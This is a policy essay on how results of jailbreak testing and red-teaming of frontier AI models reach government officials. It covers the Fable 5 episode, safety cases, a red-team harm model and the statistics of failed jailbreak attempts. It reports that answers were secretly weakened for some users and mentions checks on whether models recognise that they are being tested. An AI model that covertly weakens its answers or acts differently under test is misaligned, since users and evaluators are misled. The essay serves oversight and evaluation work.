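A system card can contain facts that outsiders would struggle to discover. Anthropic disclosed in Claude Fable 5's card that it deliberately weakened the model's answers to some requests without telling the user. According to Fortune, Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. A tester who hadn't read the card could have mistaken a weakened answer for the limit of the model's ability.

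The developer also decides which outside findings to print. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Readers can't tell whether CAISI found nothing or nobody published what it found. UK AISI may have found more because it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

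### What CAISI could tell the public

Government testers with early access can choose their own attacks, but their results matter only if the people making the decision see them. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June order, but Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on what happened. The article cites a Politico list of seven officials who weighed in on the White House's first response, none of whom worked for CAISI. CAISI's head, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

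Days after the executive order of 2 June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. Some of its work still appeared in July, in a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI, but that was a Chinese model.

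Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let CAISI publish again. He notes in his letter that, under the order, the director of the NSA decides when to share the government's classified assessments with developers and researchers (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A developer that doesn't receive a finding can't fix the weakness or dispute the result.

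When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". The instruction makes this verdict harder to check, and CAISI does not appear to have published it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the researchers "described" the safeguards in those words. The magazine's source is still Anthropic, but its wording makes the endorsement sound stronger, because it suggests that the researchers chose the phrase rather than agreed with it. Even if CAISI signed a statement to this effect, an official would still need to know how long the testers spent, what they tried and what got through.

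A claim about test results can also become broader as people repeat it. Anthropic's figure of more than 99% blocked covered only the Amazon technique, but the subheading of Jacobs's *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* describes safeguards that block nearly all known exploits. An official who read only that subheading would think Anthropic had tested its defences against every known attack.

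### How the Fable 5 evidence reached each side

The Amazon finding began as a written report and reached the Treasury Secretary through a conversation. Anthropic said that the order that followed gave no details of the national security concern, and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic then reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It could test the technique described there but could not know whether officials had other concerns.

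Amazon's position made an independent check more important. It was already a large investor in Anthropic and could invest another $20 billion, according to Jacobs, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. But even a sincere company can report only the attack that worked. CAISI could have repeated the technique on Fable 5 and on weaker models, and recorded how often each model produced the same result.

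The weakness in Anthropic's reply was that the company itself defined what counted as a minor jailbreak, chose the models for comparison, ran the tests and graded its own flaw as minor. The grade may well have been right, but officials had a reason to want someone else to do the grading, particularly since the company was losing sales every day the model stayed offline.

Officials also mixed evidence about the jailbreak with evidence about the company. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's response to the government's concerns. A developer's attitude matters because a company that won't repair a serious flaw is more dangerous than one that will. But that attitude is not evidence of how much an attacker gains from the flaw. If officials had recorded the two points separately,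 Anthropic could have answered the one about the jailbreak with tests and the one about its conduct with a promise to act.

### UK AISI's principles for testing safeguards

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps that would make such an exchange easier to follow. UK AISI also offers developers a template with specific questions to answer.

1. **State the requirement.** The developer says what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
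2. **Describe the safeguards.** These include measures that keep people from using the system at all, measures that stop users from getting harmful help, and measures that keep both working over time.
3. **Collect evidence.** This can come from red-teaming, fixed sets of prompts or automated attacks. Outsiders should either gather some of it or assess what the developer has gathered.
4. **Plan regular retests.** A safeguard that was good enough at release may fail when someone invents a new jailbreak.
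5. **Decide whether the evidence is sufficient.** The developer writes a justification, shows it to relevant outsiders for criticism and publishes a version, with redactions if necessary.

Stating the requirement beforehand would have helped most in June, when Anthropic and the government were judging Fable 5 by different standards. The principles don't specify which standard applies, and under them the developer judges whether its own evidence is sufficient.

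### What a safety case adds

A safety case presents the evidence as an argument about one use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which limits the argument to "a given application in a given environment". A safety case for the public version of GPT-6 Astra would therefore not cover the version that Daybreak members use.

The same work distinguishes two arguments about misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't do the dangerous thing. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model can do it and argues that the safeguards prevent misuse. An official needs to know which argument the developer is making, because a jailbreak could invalidate a control case. It wouldn't affect an inability case if testers had confirmed, with the safeguards off, that the model can't do the dangerous thing.

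Engineers in other safety-critical industries have long written safety cases, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate about them for frontier AI "nascent". A full safety case may also be too long for the person who has to decide. Anthropic estimated, in its own sketches of such arguments, that a complete case could easily run to hundreds of pages. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) warns that regulators still need the processes and staff to review them. CAISI has about $15 million this year for all its work, so it would struggle to review a document that long for every major release.

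### From red-team effort to expected harm

Red-teaming shows how hard a model is to jailbreak, but an official also needs to know how much harm to expect. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) connect red-teaming results to expected harm for an imaginary developer. Three of them work at UK AISI, which introduced the example in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*.

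In this example, a hypothetical model could help a novice, meaning someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm. Experts write a set of harmful requests that a novice would need answered, and red-teamers try to get the answers. The developer records how many requests each red-teamer gets answered and how long it takes. To keep bans from interrupting the test, the developer tells red-teamers when they would have been banned and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban.

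The developer then estimates the expected harm per year:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of people who attempt the project in a year, D is the average harm from a success, f(t) describes how long people are willing to work on it, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The developer calculates R with and without the model. The difference is the harm the model adds, which must stay below a threshold set in advance.

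Safeguards lower R by making the project take longer. If an attacker needs answers to r requests and an unguarded model answers Q requests a day, getting them takes r/Q days. Safeguards add E(r) days of jailbreaking, so

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

The attacker has the same chance of success as before but reaches it later, and many will have given up by then.

Suppose 20 people a year start such a project. With an unguarded model, half of them would keep going for the 60 days it takes to have a 10% chance of success, which gives one success a year. If safeguards add 100 days and only 5% of people would continue for 160, the expected number of successes falls to 0.1 a year. Without any model it would be 0.04, so the guarded model adds 0.06 successes a year. If each success killed 1,000 people, the guarded model would add 60 expected deaths a year.

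With a threshold of 50 deaths, the developer could not release the model. But if only 4% of people were patient enough, the model would add 40 deaths and the developer could release it. The decision would depend on a one-point difference in an estimate of attackers' patience, which no red-team exercise can measure. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation is a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that a developer who makes every estimate cautious may end up "crying wolf".

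The calculation is still useful because the full safety case lists the claims it depends on, so an official who doubts one can ask for better evidence on that point without rejecting the whole argument. The test requests must represent what attackers would ask for. The red-teamers must be more skilled on average than the attackers, have at least the same resources, be paid well for succeeding, and have no shares in the company or other reason to hold back. The tested safeguards must be no stronger than those customers will face, and the model must behave in the test as it does in use.

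Testing also has to continue after release. The imaginary developer lets red-teamers search for months and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a real attacker might. If the estimated risk is heading towards the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless, but the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so one month was soon enough to respond.

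That result depends on novices needing a long time to finish. Clymer and colleagues leave open how to make such a case when harm can follow within days or after a few requests. A single answer that exposes a critical flaw in widely used software could cause harm that quickly, so their method suits biological weapons better than the danger officials feared from Fable 5.

### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases before training continues

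On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed moving this kind of argument to an earlier stage. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases. OpenAI calls this goal an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

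The proposal responds mainly to misconduct by models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that it covers only reinforcement learning, not a model's release or its use inside the company. Developers would check whether models recognise that they are being tested, and would set limits at which training must stop. They would also store records of agents' activity so that nobody can alter them later. This last measure would directly help officials, because a safety case is worth little if the model or an employee could have changed the transcripts behind it.

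By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and then to release. These reviews take place inside the company.

OpenAI's leaders made a further proposal, reported on 1 December, that every laboratory should demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models cross an agreed ability threshold. They left open who would enforce this and what governments would do. They also proposed basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI published its own scores, but they come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. An official would have to rely on the developer's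 own figure to decide whether a safety case was due.

### 300 attempts and no universal jailbreak

Even a careful test can mislead an official if the summary leaves out the test's limits. Suppose 300 hired testers each spend a day attacking a model with published techniques, and none finds a universal jailbreak. The person writing the briefing could describe this result in at least three ways.

"None found" is accurate, but a busy reader may take it to mean that no universal jailbreak exists. It also does not give the size of the test, so a developer that had hired only three testers could write the same words.

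Reporting a result as "100% blocked" is misleading because it sounds like a measurement of how strong the safeguards are. The testers measured only whether their own attempts were blocked, and someone else might succeed.

The statement "A true rate of up to about 1% cannot be excluded" shows the reader how much the test could have missed. If each tester had a 1% chance of success, all 300 would fail only about 5% of the time, so 1% is the upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence. The same reasoning applies to FAR.AI's 1,000 failed candidates.

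The general shortcut, called the rule of three, puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 3/n after n independent attempts with no successes. It works because, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures, (1 − p)^n, is close to e^(−np) when p is small, and e^(−3) is about 5%. With 3,000 testers, the limit would be 0.1%. With only three, the shortcut is inaccurate, and the exact calculation gives a limit of 63%.

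Readers can also misread this version to mean that 1% of attackers will succeed, when the true rate could be zero. But if it were 1%, about 100 out of 10,000 similar attackers would find a universal jailbreak, and any of them could publish it for everyone else. A clearer sentence for an official would be: "300 testers each spent a day looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, but up to about 1 in 100 people like them might still find one."

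The words "people like them" matter because the 300 attempts sample only what hired testers can do in a day with published techniques. They set no limit on the success of a specialist who works for three months, a state with its own research team or someone who uses a method invented next week. No formula can correct for this, because the test included no such attackers. UK AISI lists new ways around safeguards among the outside developments that can change what a model can do for its users after a test.

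The attempts must also be independent. If the 300 attempts were ten ideas with 30 small variations each, the effective number could be closer to ten, and the upper limit would be about 26% instead of 1%.

Anthropic reported thousands of hours of red-teaming for Fable 5, but officials can't make even this simple calculation from a total of hours, because it requires the number of attempts. They would need to know how many separate people or teams tried, how long each had, and whether they all attacked the same version of the safeguards.

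### A one-page briefing for the person who decides

An official with an hour to decide can't read a long safety case, but can read one page that cites it. The entries below are for an invented model.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Ability without safeguards | Completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts |
| Baseline | The best model that anyone can already use for this without a jailbreak completed it in 1 of 10 |
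| Attackers assumed | Skilled individuals with one day, ordinary accounts and published techniques; not states or specialist teams |
| Effort spent | 300 testers, 2,400 hours in total, on the version customers will use |
| Failures found | No universal jailbreak, though a rate of up to about 1% can't be excluded; four narrow ones, one of which produced an exploit that the baseline model could not |
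| False positives | Blocked 150 of 5,000 harmless security requests (3%) |
| Repair time | Three narrow jailbreaks repaired in two to six days; one still open after nine |
| Who tested | A contractor paid by the developer; a government institute repeated 30 of the 300 attempts |
| What is unknown | Attacks spread over several accounts; requests in languages other than English |

The first two entries show what an attacker could gain if the safeguards failed. Testers should run the baseline model on the same tasks, including difficult ones. Here the gap is large, so the open jailbreak deserves more attention than the reassuring result from 300 testers. An official might delay the release until the developer fixes the jailbreak, or ask what else a user would need to do to turn the exploit into an attack.

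The page that reports jailbreak results should also report false positives, because they show what defenders lose when safeguards block legitimate requests. If the developer promises to fix an open jailbreak by blocking more requests, the official should ask for a new false-positive figure. The page should also give the slowest repair time as well as the average, because attackers can use a jailbreak until it is fixed.

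Someone other than the developer should write the briefing, and the developer should be able to add a short written reply. The briefing needs a date, the exact version of the model and safeguards, and an explanation of any figure the writer could not confirm. It should not contain an overall verdict such as "minor" or "extraordinarily strong", which would tempt readers to skip the evidence.

### What the public version can leave out

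The government has good reason to remove working jailbreak prompts, the harmful answers they produced and details of unpatched software flaws. It can also remove intelligence about particular groups and exact classifier settings, which would help attackers avoid detection. UK AISI accepts that some safeguard details are commercially sensitive and that developers need not share them with everyone.

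These reasons rarely justify hiding the number of attempts, the hours spent, the type of attacker, the share of harmless requests blocked or the name of the organisation that ran the tests. Reporting that 300 testers failed doesn't tell an attacker what to try. OpenAI has published UK AISI's results on GPT-5.6 Sol without publishing the attacks.

An exact ability score may be sensitive if it would show a hostile state which targets a model can break into. The public version could then give a range, while reviewers with security clearance see the exact score. If a serious jailbreak still works, the government can withhold the entry describing it until the developer has fixed the problem, then publish the entry with the dates the jailbreak was reported and fixed.
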